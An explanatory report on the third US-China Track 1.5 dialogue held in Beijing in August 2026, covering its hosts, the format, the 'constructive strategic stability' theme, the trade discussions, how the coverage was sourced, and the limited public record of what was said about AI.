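# The third US-China Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing, August 2026, and its place in talks on artificial intelligence

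## What is a Track 1.5 dialogue, and who runs this one?

On 25 August 2026, about 40 Chinese and American participants met in Beijing for the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, a semi-official meeting. The Asia Society, an American non-profit organisation, and a department of the Chinese Communist Party co-hosted it. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) that participants called for cooperation in fields including trade, food security and artificial intelligence (AI).

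### The three tracks

Diplomats number the channels between two countries by how official they are. Track 1 is official diplomacy between governments. Track 2 is talks between private individuals, such as scholars and former officials, who do not speak for their governments. In Track 1.5, serving officials meet with private individuals, and nothing they say binds either government. *中美之间为何需要1.5轨？* ("Why do China and the US need a Track 1.5?"), an explainer from the state-run China News Service that Eastmoney reprinted in 2026, divides the tracks in much the same way, as does Cai's report for Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Chinese Communist Party's diplomatic arm in 'candid and constructive' meeting*.

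The tracks differ in what an official can say. Suppose the subject is export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. In a Track 1 negotiation, a Chinese trade official states the position that superiors have cleared, and if the official offers something in return for looser controls, Washington may treat it as China's offer. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, the same official can admit which control hurts most, or ask what the Americans would want for easing it, without committing anyone. The official does not take part in Track 2. A retired colleague can propose an entire deal there and tell the ministry afterwards how the Americans reacted, but the Americans have to guess whether anyone in government supports the idea.

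An older series had serving officials on the American side too. In June 2013, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a research body founded by Congress, took a delegation to two Track 1.5 meetings in Beijing. The delegation included Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, Gary Roughead, a retired head of the US Navy, and officials from the Pentagon and the State Department. The institute said the aim was to move quickly beyond "intractable official government statements".

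The Asia Society's series looks different, because only the Chinese side seems to send officials. For August 2026, Xinhua lists people from Chinese government departments and local governments, and "strategic and business community figures" on the American side. Feng (2026) writes in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, a report for the party-owned Global Times, that government officials from both countries took part, but the only officials Feng lists are Chinese. The China News Service explainer describes the 2024 round similarly, with Chinese ministries on one side and the Asia Society on the other. Going by these public accounts, the meeting is Track 1.5 for Beijing and close to Track 2 for Washington. American participants can report what Chinese officials said when they return home, but they can't tell those officials with any authority what the US administration thinks.

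Organisers choose these labels themselves and apply them loosely. In November 2023 the Aspen Strategy Group, an American policy forum, met in San Francisco with a delegation from the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School. Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2023* classes this meeting as Track 2 because both delegations were made up of former officials, academics and business leaders. A month earlier, Cai reports, the head of a Chinese friendship association met a former majority leader of the California State Senate in what was called a Track 1.5 dialogue. Other countries use the format too. China and South Korea held their first Track 1.5 dialogue in 2015, according to the China News Service.

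### The International Department

The Chinese host is the International Department of the party's Central Committee, which some English-language writers call the International Liaison Department. It handles the party's foreign relations, and its basic task is to manage ties with political parties abroad. It has the rank of a ministry, according to Caixin's *China Names Security Veteran Liu Haixing to Lead Party’s International Department* (2025).

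China has two bodies that can look like a foreign service from outside. The foreign ministry belongs to the state and deals with other governments. It runs 279 embassies and consulates and carries out most foreign policy, according to *China’s Foreign Affairs Apparatus Grapples with Succession Challenges* (Cunningham, 2025). The International Department belongs to the party, is smaller, and has a narrower remit. Both answer to the office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Xi Jinping chairs the commission, and as of November 2025 Wang Yi was both director of its office and foreign minister, the lower-ranking of the two posts.

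For most of its history the department had little to do with Americans. Yew (2025), in *Career diplomat takes over CPC's international department*, describes it as the main channel to other communist states such as North Korea. Its contacts have since widened. South China Morning Post's *Communist Party diplomat Liu Jianchao steps up role* attributes part of the change to Liu, a former ambassador at ease with foreigners, who led the department from 2022. In April 2023, when much of the Chinese state's own contact with the US was stalled, Liu received the US ambassador, Nicholas Burns. Relations had been all but frozen since February, when the US shot down what it said was a Chinese spy balloon, and Liu was the most senior official in Beijing to meet an American representative in months, Cai reports. The first Track 1.5 round followed six months later.

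Liu Jianchao no longer runs the department. Caixin's *62岁中联部原部长刘建超被开除党籍* (2026), which reports his expulsion from the party, dates his last public engagement to 30 July 2025, in Algiers. The authorities detained him soon after the trip, according to sources in South China Morning Post's *Veteran Chinese diplomat Liu Haixing to head Communist Party’s International Department*. At the end of September, the department's website listed Liu Haixing as its new head. He still holds the post and gave the keynote speech in August 2026.

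The official reason came more than a year late. On 29 October 2026, two months after the Beijing dialogue, the Central Committee confirmed Liu Jianchao's expulsion from the party for serious violations of discipline and law, a charge that can cover a great deal. The same meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, according to Loo (2026) in *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*. Before the verdict, Cunningham relayed press reports that investigators were looking at Liu's years as an anti-corruption official in Zhejiang province, from 2015 to 2018, but thought it also possible that Xi, or a rival, had wanted to remove a strong candidate for higher office. The verdict does not settle which explanation is right, and both could be true.

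Liu Haixing comes from the security side of the party as much as from diplomacy. Born in 1963, Liu joined the foreign ministry in 1985, headed its European department and rose to assistant minister. Liu's previous post was in the office of the National Security Commission (Zhao, 2025, *Liu Haixing named head of International Department*), another body that Xi chairs. Liu has never served as an ambassador or vice foreign minister, but Cunningham considers Liu the most likely successor to Wang Yi at the 2027 party congress because no other career diplomat of high enough rank is left.

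### The Asia Society

The American host, the Asia Society, is a private non-profit organisation in New York, not a party or government body. John D. Rockefeller III founded it in 1956 to acquaint Americans with Asia. It does policy research and also puts on exhibitions and performances. It is a charity under American tax law, and most of its money comes from gifts and grants from individuals, companies and foundations.

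John Thornton, who co-chairs the Society's board of trustees, is the only American Xinhua names in its reports on either Beijing round. He is a former president of the investment bank Goldman Sachs and later taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, is less directly connected with the series. He became the Society's president in 2021 and left in 2023 to be Australia's ambassador in Washington, so someone else ran the Society during the first two rounds. In January 2026 the Australian government announced that he would leave Washington early and return as the Society's president. Rudd speaks Mandarin and has written a critical book on Xi's ideology, which makes the Society a less comfortable partner for the party than its guest lists alone might suggest.

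### The rounds of 2023 and 2024

The first round took place by video link in October 2023, a month before Xi and President Biden met in San Francisco. The China News Service later gave the round's theme as how to strengthen communication, control differences and find the right way for the two countries to get along in a new period. Very little about the discussion is public. Cai reports that Xinhua called the exchange "candid and constructive" and said, "without elaborating", that it covered ways to improve communication and cooperation and to manage conflicts. That account does not mention AI.

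A meeting in New York followed on 8 January 2024. It was not a numbered round, but Asia Society (2024) described it as part of the same Track 1.5 initiative, and it is the only meeting in these first two years for which a statement from the American host is available. Liu Jianchao led a delegation of party and government officials to a closed-door roundtable at the Society's headquarters. According to the statement, the subjects included geopolitics, economics and technology, with no specific mention of AI. Liu also gave a talk at the Society that day and promised to promote "Track 1.5 diplomacy", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese diplomat Liu Jianchao pledges stronger ties with US*.

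The second numbered round brought some 30 people together in Beijing on 13 June 2024 under the theme "sharing perspectives and finding solutions on key and urgent issues". Its conclusions are known from a readout, a meeting summary that one party publishes and whose contents that party chooses. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *The second China-U.S. Track 1.5 Dialogue*, reports that both sides agreed the two countries should keep to peaceful coexistence, avoid conflict and confrontation, manage risks better and keep talking. It also reports agreement that they should deepen cooperation in "economy, trade, climate change, health, and artificial intelligence" and expand exchanges, especially among the young.

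AI entered the published record of the series in June 2024, as the last item in a list of five. The two governments had held their first official talks on AI shortly before, which explains the timing. *Urgent, key issues discussed in Dialogue* (Zhou, 2024), a report for the state-run China Daily, mentions those talks among the contacts that had resumed since San Francisco. It also quotes Zhang Tengjun, a scholar at the foreign ministry's think tank, who put AI with climate change and health among the subjects that are "less politically sensitive". This understated the tension over AI even then. Washington had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, and Beijing had objected loudly both times. Zhang may have been thinking of safety or medicine, but the readout does not say what cooperation in AI would consist of. Two years later,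 Xinhua's list still included AI but no longer mentioned climate change.

### Did the earlier rounds produce "concrete proposals"?

On the morning of the August 2026 meeting, the state broadcaster, CCTV, made a larger claim for the series, saying that earlier meetings had produced "a range of concrete proposals" for exchanges and cooperation in politics, trade, technology and other fields. That wording is from the English version carried in Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026). The Chinese text, carried by the financial site Wallstreetcn in *中美1.5轨对话今天在北京举行*, uses *juti jianyi* for "concrete proposals". *Jianyi* can mean a suggestion as well as a proposal, so the English is slightly firmer than the original.

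A concrete proposal should name an action and who would take it. For example, two institutes might exchange test results, or two ministries might appoint contact points. The published accounts of the earlier meetings contain no such proposals. Xinhua's report on the first round, as Cai relays it, gives only general subjects. The readout of the second lists fields in which the two sides "should" cooperate. The closest thing to a decision in any of these accounts is a commitment to continue the dialogue, recorded in the Asia Society's statement on the New York meeting.

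Participants may well have made detailed suggestions in private, as the format is meant to allow. But CCTV gave no example, so outsiders cannot check its claim or find out whether a ministry acted on any suggestion. Su Hao, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, made a more modest claim in an interview with the China News Service the day after the third round. Su said the most important result of the three rounds was a continuing platform that keeps people from different fields in touch, and not necessarily any documents. The record supports this description better than CCTV's.

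### The case against the hosts, and the reply

A dialogue can serve one of its hosts even if it produces no documents. Critics of the format argue that a party body uses such meetings to cultivate influential foreigners and spread its own wording through them.

Scholars of the department give some support to the first half of this. David Shambaugh, an American political scientist, published an early study of its "quiet diplomacy" in 2007. He described the department as, among other things, a kind of radar for identifying promising foreign politicians before they came to office. Hackenesch and Bader (2020), in *The Struggle for Minds and Influence*, studied the department's public records from the early 2000s on and found that the party had built a worldwide network of political elites through constant travel. They argue that under Xi, party contacts have gone beyond routine foreign policy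 to become a key instrument for promoting China's vision of a reformed global order and a way to pass on its experience of one-party rule. However, their evidence concerns relations between parties, and a New York non-profit whose guests are bankers and China specialists is not an obvious audience for lessons in one-party rule.

American critics in official settings go further. *Battling for Overseas Hearts and Minds* (2023), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counts foreign politicians, businesses and academic institutions among the major targets of Beijing's influence work abroad. It holds that many of those who further the party's aims do so unwittingly. Peter Mattis, who heads the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, made a similar case to the Senate in *PRC Malign influence at Home and Abroad*. He says that the party concentrates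 on people and institutions because they are the basic units of a society, and that one of its aims is to shape the world's leaders so that they respect Beijing's system of government. Both texts deal chiefly with "united front work", the party's term for winning over people outside its ranks, which is formally the job of a different department. The charge against the International Department therefore rests partly on the resemblance between its work and united front work, and neither text is evidence that the Asia Society's guests came home with changed opinions.

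The second half of the criticism, about wording, is easier to test. The International Department runs other series with Americans besides this one. Xinhua's *China, US hold 13th political party leaders dialogue* (2023) covers the oldest of them, and Xinhua's *China, US hold political dialogue in Shenzhen* (2024) covers another, which met five months after the second Track 1.5 round. The themes differed and so, presumably, did many of the guests. The phrases hardly did:

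| Meeting | How the talks went | On differences | On the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1.5, June 2024 (Xinhua) | "candid, in-depth and constructive" | "properly handle differences" | "shoulder their responsibilities as major countries" |
| Political dialogue, November 2024 (Xinhua) | "candid, profound and constructive" | "properly manage differences" | "shoulder their responsibilities as major countries" |
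| Track 1.5, August 2026 (Xinhua) | "candid, in-depth and constructive" | "properly handle differences" | "jointly address global challenges" |

Diplomatic prose is formulaic everywhere, and some of this proves only that Xinhua's editors have a template. What matters more is the grammatical subject. In each case the readout attributes the sentiments to the two sides, or to their representatives, together, so that private Americans appear to have endorsed them. Some of these sentiments are recognisably Beijing's. In March 2024 Liu Jianchao told Caixin that mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation were the basis of a constructive relationship with the US. Three months later the readout had both sides agreeing that the two countries should "adhere to peaceful coexistence". The Asia Society's statement on its own January meeting has nothing of the kind: it says that the talks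 were frank, lists the subjects and commits the Society to no view of the relationship. The gap between the two styles is good evidence that the readouts present the party's language as joint language. (The August 2026 theme, "constructive strategic stability", is a weaker example, because Trump had adopted that phrase along with Xi in May.)

Defenders of the format can accept all this and still want the meetings because of where power lies in Beijing. The party directs Chinese foreign policy, and the foreign minister, who heads a state body, ranks below the party official who runs the Central Foreign Affairs Commission's office. The International Department reports to that same office. An American who talks to the department's head is talking to someone in the chain of command, who in this case may be the next person to run the commission's office. Zhang told China Daily in 2024 that the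 format lets policymakers convey "authoritative information" in an unofficial setting, which is most useful when official channels work badly, as they did in 2023.

This reply justifies taking part for the sake of access, but it does not oblige the American side to leave the published account to its hosts. The Society's statement of January 2024 shows that the American side can publish a short, neutral text of its own. Access to a person can also be lost. Many Western analysts had expected Liu Jianchao, then the department's head, to become foreign minister, and one think-tank report that Cunningham cites called him a "shadow foreign minister". Americans who had spent two years getting to know him then had to start again with a successor who had worked in Europe and the security apparatus. A further difficulty on AI is that the department handles relations with foreign political parties.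 It does not write China's AI rules or negotiate over chips, so whatever its officials hear on either subject is useful only if they pass it on to the ministries that do.

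## What happened in Beijing on 24 and 25 August 2026?

On Monday 24 August, the day before the dialogue, the American delegation met senior Chinese officials, including Wang Huning. Wang sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, and chairs the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. He far outranks Liu Haixing, who hosted the dialogue.

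According to Xinhua's *China's top political advisor meets U.S. delegates* (2026), Wang told the Americans that China was ready to carry out what Xi and Trump had agreed in May, strengthen practical cooperation and manage differences. He also wanted the two countries to "respect each other's core interests", a phrase that in Chinese diplomacy refers above all to Taiwan. Xinhua did not name the American speakers, but reported that "the U.S. side" called the rapport between the two presidents the most valuable part of the relationship. The U.S. side agreed that both countries should act on the May consensus, and mentioned cooperation between companies, exchanges between their people, and protection against risks such as those from AI. Xinhua did not report any American reply on core interests.

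The delegation also met Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, that Monday. *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026), a three-sentence notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that they exchanged views on relations and on cooperation in various fields. Kevin Rudd attended as president of the Asia Society, but he does not appear in the published accounts of the next day, so it is unclear whether he stayed for the dialogue.

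### Who took part on 25 August

The dialogue took place on Tuesday 25 August under the theme "Constructive Strategic Stability – Practical China-US Cooperation in the New Era". Xinhua reported about 40 participants from the two countries combined, but did not give a number for each. The Chinese side included officials and people from think tanks and universities.

Chinese media named five people on the American side. John Thornton, the Asia Society's co-chair, led the delegation. Christopher Nixon Cox is a grandson of President Richard Nixon and sits on the board of the Richard Nixon Foundation. Sean Stein is president of the US-China Business Council, an association of around 270 American companies that do business with China. Craig Allen, a former US ambassador to Brunei, ran the council before Stein and is now a fellow at the Asia Society. The fifth is a non-resident fellow of the Society's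 China centre, whom Xinhua's Chinese-language feature of 27 August quotes on AI safety under the Chinese name Gu Minde.

The feature describes the American guests as influential in economics, politics, security, culture and technology, but the five named guests appear to be a narrower group. Three hold positions at the Asia Society, and two have led the Business Council, whose members depend on reasonably calm relations with China. Chinese media did not quote anyone defending US restrictions on Chinese technology.

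No account names a serving US official, though Feng's says that officials from both countries took part. The Xinhua feature mentions "government officials" without giving their nationality. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a newsletter from a communications consultancy, refers to "officials, former officials" and others without naming them. A US embassy diplomat could have attended unannounced, but nothing published shows that one did.

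Unlike the first round in 2023, the August dialogue ran alongside official diplomacy that was working well, so neither government needed it to pass messages. Kreab reports that on 26 August the US ambassador, David Perdue, met China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and said that Washington was preparing for Xi's visit in September.

Xinhua quotes Chinese participants from several fields. Chen Dongxiao, head of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, said that turning consensus into results would take time and that exchanges between the two countries still faced obstacles. Sun Qiang, from a research centre of the National Health Commission, said everyone present agreed that health was a field of low sensitivity and high return, and that progress there could encourage cooperation elsewhere. Gong Tianpeng, composer in residence at a Shanghai orchestra, talked about Chinese and American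 musicians performing a symphonic work on Peking opera. Yang Yang, a member of the advisory body that Wang Huning chairs, suggested working together on the sports industry and public fitness. Xinhua also reported that many speakers overran their time.

### What Xi and Trump agreed in May

The first agenda item was political trust, and the public accounts of it mostly concern one phrase, "constructive strategic stability".

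"Strategic stability" is a Cold War term for a situation in which neither of two nuclear powers has a reason to strike first, because the other would survive to strike back. The word "constructive" is the new part. In May 2026, after talks in Beijing, Xi announced that he and Trump had agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond". Trump had roughly three years left in his term.

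The Chinese readout of those talks, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), contains a four-part definition, which is Xi's own. Trump's remarks in the same text are warm but do not include the phrase. The evidence that Washington adopted it is a White House fact sheet, which called for such a relationship on the basis of "fairness and reciprocity". Wang Yi explained the four parts to the press a day after the talks, in remarks that Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports. Liu Haixing went through the same four points in his speech on 25 August, as Feng relates it:

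| Xi Jinping, 14 May | Wang Yi, 15 May | Liu Haixing, 25 August |
|---|---|---|
| "positive stability with cooperation as the mainstay" | Exchanges and cooperation should make relations more resilient | Enlarge common interests and make cooperation the anchor |
| "healthy stability with competition within proper limits" | Reject zero-sum games, in which one side wins at the other's expense | Uphold mutual benefit and reject zero-sum games |
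| "constant stability with manageable differences" | Relations should not fluctuate "like a roller coaster" | Seek common ground while managing differences |
| "lasting stability with expectable peace" | Allow no conflict, confrontation or war | Observe the bottom line of no conflict and no confrontation |

On the third point, Wang Yi's image of a roller coaster fits 2025 well, and few people in either capital would want to repeat that year. The two countries raised tariffs on each other to more than 100%, then walked them back. They also fought over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, before the two presidents agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. A company planning a factory could not know what its parts would cost six months later.

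The second point is harder, because someone has to decide which limits are proper. A US official can describe the American rules on advanced chips, for example, as competition within limits, since they leave most trade alone and serve national security. Beijing sees them as a zero-sum game in which America tries to stay ahead by holding China back. Officials from both countries could accept Xi's second point and still disagree about the chip rules.

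In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared what the two governments published after the May summit and found this kind of gap throughout. The White House listed practical gains, such as aircraft orders, farm purchases and new boards to handle trade and investment disputes. Wang Yi's explanation of "strategic stability" also included respect for China's core interests, for each country's path of development, and for the three joint communiqués, older US-China statements that deal largely with Taiwan. Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", but the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. In her reading, Washington wanted competition to be manageable enough to bring economic and political benefits, while Beijing wanted to change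 the language used to describe the relationship.

Chinese commentators have come close to confirming the point about vocabulary. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicts that the new phrase will "help dilute the narrative of competition", meaning the habit, common in Washington since Trump's first term, of describing the relationship mainly as a contest. Another, on the website China-US Focus, argues that "constructive" means the two countries should do more than avoid conflict, by building lasting institutions and cooperating in more fields.

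The Asia Society had published its own view of the phrase in *China 5*, its China centre's newsletter, three months before it co-hosted a dialogue with the phrase in the title. Lizzi Lee wrote that Beijing's interest in the concept came from both confidence and anxiety. She said China wanted recognition as America's equal and as the originator of a new model for relations between great powers, but it also had a slowing economy and feared that competition with Washington might turn into confrontation. Lee thought the concept would let China seek limits on the rivalry while the underlying competition intensified. Her assessment is less enthusiastic than anything Chinese media attributed to the Society's delegation in August, and it suggests that the Americans knew what the theme meant to their hosts.

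Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, described Trump's acceptance of Beijing's framework as unexpected and significant, even though the two sides probably interpret it differently. A shared phrase is useful because either government can later remind the other of it. But the dialogue's theme committed the American guests to little, because their president had already adopted the wording without adopting Xi's four-part definition. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that in September the two presidents extended the phrase to a relationship "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity". This added "respect" to the White House's terms from May.

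### Liu Haixing's speech

The table shows how closely Liu followed Xi, and he did the same in the rest of the speech, as Feng reports it. Liu set out three practical paths for the two countries. The first was to overcome the "Thucydides Trap" and create a new paradigm of relations between major countries. The second was to address global challenges together and bring more stability to the world. The third was to expand cooperation in trade, public health, agriculture, tourism, exchanges between people, law enforcement and ties between localities. In May, Xi had asked in almost the same words whether the two countries could do the first two. He had also listed the same fields in the same order, except for ties between localities, which Liu added. Neither list of fields includes AI, although it was on the dialogue's agenda.

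The Thucydides Trap is the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. Graham Allison, an American political scientist, named it after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, told Feng that to talk of overcoming the trap is to reject the idea that such conflict is inevitable. In his view, competition would continue, but within limits and with enough room for cooperation. To achieve this, he said, the countries should avoid crossing "red lines" on core interests, which for China include Taiwan. If avoiding war depends on respecting China's core interests, Washington would have to do more than share a general wish for peace.

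China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026) includes a few remarks by Liu that do not come straight from the May text. He called competition between major countries normal but said it should be a healthy race, not "a life-or-death gladiatorial contest". He argued that a zero-sum approach would distort market rules, disrupt global industrial cooperation and damage market confidence. He also wanted both sides to manage their differences by sending clear policy signals. The remarks about markets could easily apply to American tariffs and chip rules, but no report says he named a particular measure.

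The speech reveals little about Chinese policy. It confirms that the party line had not changed since May, which matters slightly because Xi was due in Washington a month later. Liu has kept to that line since, using the phrase again on 12 November at another of his department's events with Americans, a dialogue between political parties in Beijing, according to Sputnik's *中联部：共同夯实中美建设性战略稳定关系基础* (2026). The more interesting remarks at a Track 1.5 meeting normally come in the closed discussion, and none of Liu's remarks there have become public.

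### Thornton's test

Thornton told China Daily that Xi and Trump were historic figures who knew each other well and had a good personal relationship, a combination he considered highly unusual. He said the benefit should be "concrete and seen by the people" in both countries. He thought the key test for the new phrase was what it would mean in practice and whether it could produce results, and he was optimistic that it would.

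The Chinese version in Xinhua's feature is softer. In it, Thornton praises the strategic guidance of the two heads of state, then says both sides should keep adding substance to the new phrase and turn the leaders' consensus into results that people can see. It includes the demand for visible results but not the idea of a test that the phrase could fail. China Daily and Xinhua do not make clear whether they were quoting the same remarks, so Thornton may have said both things on different occasions.

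Thornton also did not name a standard for the test in either account. Without one, almost any result would count as visible, including a soybean purchase that might have happened anyway. Xi had made a similar demand in May, when he insisted that the phrase was "not a slogan" and meant "actions in the same direction". But Washington and Beijing want different actions. An American voter might look for lower prices and more exports, while Beijing might look for restraint on Taiwan and looser chip rules, which most Americans would hardly notice.

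Cox also emphasised the relationship between the two presidents, which he called "the most important thing" and said gave him confidence. He recalled his grandfather's visit to China in 1972 and drew the lesson that "nothing happens without courage". Thornton, Cox and the unnamed "U.S. side" at the meeting with Wang Huning all rested their hopes on the presidents' friendship, but the US president must leave office in January 2029. Chen, from the Chinese side, addressed what would remain after that in the remark about the slow work of turning consensus into results.

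### Trade

Most of the published remarks on trade come from Allen and Stein. Allen warned against decoupling, which means deliberately cutting trade, investment and technology ties between two economies. He told China Daily that it would "make us both poorer" and that "neither side can afford to decouple". He described the two economies as the engines of global growth and called for an open environment for trade and investment.

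Some separation had already happened by then. *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026), the Business Council's annual report on its members, reports that direct trade in goods between the two countries fell in 2025 to its lowest level since 2009, and that American goods exports to China dropped by 26%, or $36.9 billion. Allen's warning makes most sense as advice against further separation.

Stein made a different argument. "Think of China not as a market but as a platform", he said, meaning that an American company can gain from being in China even when it sells little there. It works with Chinese suppliers and partners, learns to develop products faster, and uses what it has learned in other countries. Sullivan compares the country to a boxing gym for Western companies. The council's survey gives Stein's argument some support. Asked how their presence in China made them more competitive globally,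 49% of the companies that answered said that lessons from China carried over to other markets, 45% mentioned insight into future competitors, and 37% said that research and development in China contributed to products they sell worldwide. But the most common answer, at 55%, was the economies of scale that come from access to the Chinese market.

China Daily supported Stein's case by citing the same survey, in which 95% of the companies that answered the question called their business in China at least somewhat important to their global competitiveness. The council surveyed its members in February and March 2026 and received 175 responses, but only 141 companies answered this question. Of these, 80% called China important or very important, up from 66% a year earlier, and 15% called it somewhat important. The remaining 5% said that it was not important or that they did not know.

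China Daily describes the 95% figure accurately, but some other sources overstate it. In June, People's Daily's *Decoupling?* (2026) said 95% of companies considered their Chinese operations "integral" to their edge in global markets, which is much stronger than "somewhat important". The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Behind the Numbers*, an interview with Stein from early August, also overstates the figure, introducing it as the share who find their China operations "important". Xinhua's feature on the dialogue avoided the problem by using the 80% figure.

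According to the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Member Survey* (2026), the press release that accompanied the results, most respondents represent large American multinationals that have operated in China for decades. The survey would not include a company that gave up on China and let its membership lapse, or a small Ohio manufacturer that competes with Chinese imports. It is good evidence that the American companies still in China value being there, but it does not measure what American business as a whole thinks about decoupling.

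The same companies had many complaints, which the Chinese reports on the dialogue left out. Tariffs affected 72% of them, and only about half planned to invest in China in 2026. Competition from Chinese firms was the most common limit on their profits there, and in its report the council objects to Chinese subsidies and to rules that favour domestic suppliers. Of the companies affected by US export controls and sanctions, 61% had lost sales to Chinese competitors. Stein said in June that the results should be "a wake-up call to policymakers in both countries" and that talks had to include "structural issues in China's economy and industrial policy". He may have repeated this in Beijing, but nobody there published any such remarks.

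Meanwhile, the two governments were disputing tariffs and sanctions. People's Daily Online reported in a headline on 20 August that China had urged the US to repeal its tariffs on drones and drone parts immediately. Washington had imposed them under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. On 25 August, the day of the dialogue, the site reported in another headline that a Chinese spokesperson had rejected US allegations against Chinese technology companies. Two days later, according to Kreab, China's commerce ministry opposed an additional 7.5% tariff that Washington was considering on Chinese imports. That tariff would have followed an investigation into Chinese overcapacity under Section 301, which allows the US to retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. Kreab also mentions new US sanctions on Chinese entities with links to Iran. The Busan truce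 was due to expire in November.

Allen and Stein were therefore arguing for open trade in a week when Washington was preparing to restrict it further, and no one in the American delegation had the authority to stop a tariff. They could tell Chinese officials how American companies would respond, and perhaps tell Washington how Beijing would. Judging by the survey, they also had reason to ask Beijing for changes such as equal treatment for foreign companies in government purchasing, but it is not known whether they did.

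### Where the public accounts come from

Most of the coverage is based on a few Chinese sources. The International Department posted a release on its WeChat account, CCTV published an item that morning, and Xinhua and China Daily carried remarks by attendees. Coverage outside China mainly repeated these sources. *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, relied on CCTV and appeared shortly before 1 p.m. Beijing time.

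Details changed as outlets repeated one another. At 12:33 pm, Global Times, citing CCTV, wrote that participants "will hold discussions" on political trust, trade, and cooperation in AI and technology. By 10:57 pm, Feng, also citing CCTV, was reporting in nearly the same words that they "discussed" these subjects. CCTV may have issued a second report in between, but the similar wording suggests that Feng put the morning's agenda into the past tense. Kreab's newsletter includes the American praise for the presidents' rapport in its account of the dialogue, although Xinhua had reported it from the meeting with Wang Huning the day before.

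No account from the Asia Society, an American participant or the US government appears to be public, so the Americans' words are available only as Chinese state media selected them. The date, the hosts and the theme are reliable, because several outlets agree on them and nobody had a motive to invent them. The quotations from Thornton, Cox, Allen and Stein are probably genuine, since these are public figures who could object to a false one, though an editor chose which sentences to include. The sentences that begin with "both sides" or "the U.S. side" are more doubtful, because they are not attributed to any named American and they follow the language that the party uses elsewhere.

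The published American remarks contain nothing on Taiwan, chip controls or Chinese subsidies. About 40 specialists spending a day on US-China relations probably raised at least one of these subjects, but a reader cannot tell whether the Americans avoided them out of tact or editors left their comments out.

Xinhua's feature openly describes what the Chinese side wanted from the day. According to the feature, those present felt that the visits help China understand American concerns and positions, and that the guests can carry China's voice back to the United States. An American would have reason to describe the purpose differently, perhaps as a chance to press Chinese officials on the complaints in the Business Council's survey. Even a short statement from the Asia Society would have shown which of the joint sentences its delegation accepted.

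## What did the meeting say about AI?

Very little of what participants said about AI is public. The only participants with published remarks on AI are two Americans, Christopher Nixon Cox and the Asia Society fellow whom Xinhua calls Gu Minde, and both talked about preventing harm. The other public statements come from the agenda, a joint summary, the American delegation's meeting with Wang Huning the day before the dialogue, and two Chinese scholars who did not take part.

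| Who | Occasion | Reported statement on AI | Kind of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The U.S. side" (Xinhua) | Meeting with Wang Huning, 24 August | Both countries should guard against risks such as those from AI | Managing risks |
| Agenda (CCTV) | Morning of 25 August | Participants will explore cooperation in AI and technology | Not specified |
| Both sides together (Xinhua) | Summary, evening of 25 August | AI is one of six areas for exchange and cooperation | Not specified |
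| Liu Haixing (Feng, China Daily) | Keynote speech, 25 August | None reported | None |
| Cox (China Daily) | Remarks published on 26 August | The countries can agree on many things, such as preventing harm to children | Managing risks |
| Gu Minde (Xinhua) | Remarks published on 27 August | The countries should build safety guardrails and a defence against misuse | Managing risks |
| Zhou Mi (Feng) | Outside comment, 25 August | Talks on AI could reveal shared interests and prepare practical cooperation | Not specified |
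| Wang Yiwei (Feng) | Outside comment, 25 August | The countries should set up regular cooperation on AI safety and other global issues | Managing risks |

### From agenda item to "key topic"

At 9:01 on the morning of the meeting, the news site ifeng carried CCTV's notice that participants would explore cooperation in AI and technology. Headlines soon made this sound like more than a plan. Global Times wrote that the dialogue "focuses on" AI cooperation, among other subjects, and MLex wrote that it "explores" AI, although both articles still described the talks as upcoming. That evening, Feng restated the agenda in the past tense.

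The only new information on AI that day came at 6 pm, in Xinhua's Chinese summary. It listed six areas for exchange and cooperation, in this order: trade, contacts between people, ties between localities, health care, AI and food security. The Chinese text says that "the two sides should" promote cooperation in these areas, but doesn't make clear whose opinion this is. Xinhua's English version says "representatives" called for it, which could mean all of them or only a few. Neither version explains what the two countries would do together on AI.

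AI was also a smaller part of the agenda than the headlines suggest. According to the China News Service explainer, the dialogue had four agenda items. Political trust and trade each had their own item, the third combined AI and technology with international and regional affairs, and the fourth covered health care and exchanges between people.

Xinhua's Chinese-language feature of 27 August went further than any earlier report by calling AI safety "one of the key topics" of the dialogue. The feature is better evidence that participants discussed AI than Feng's change of tense. One of its three reporters, Cao Jiayue, had also written the summary on the day, and details such as speakers running over time suggest that someone on the team was in the room or talked to people who were.

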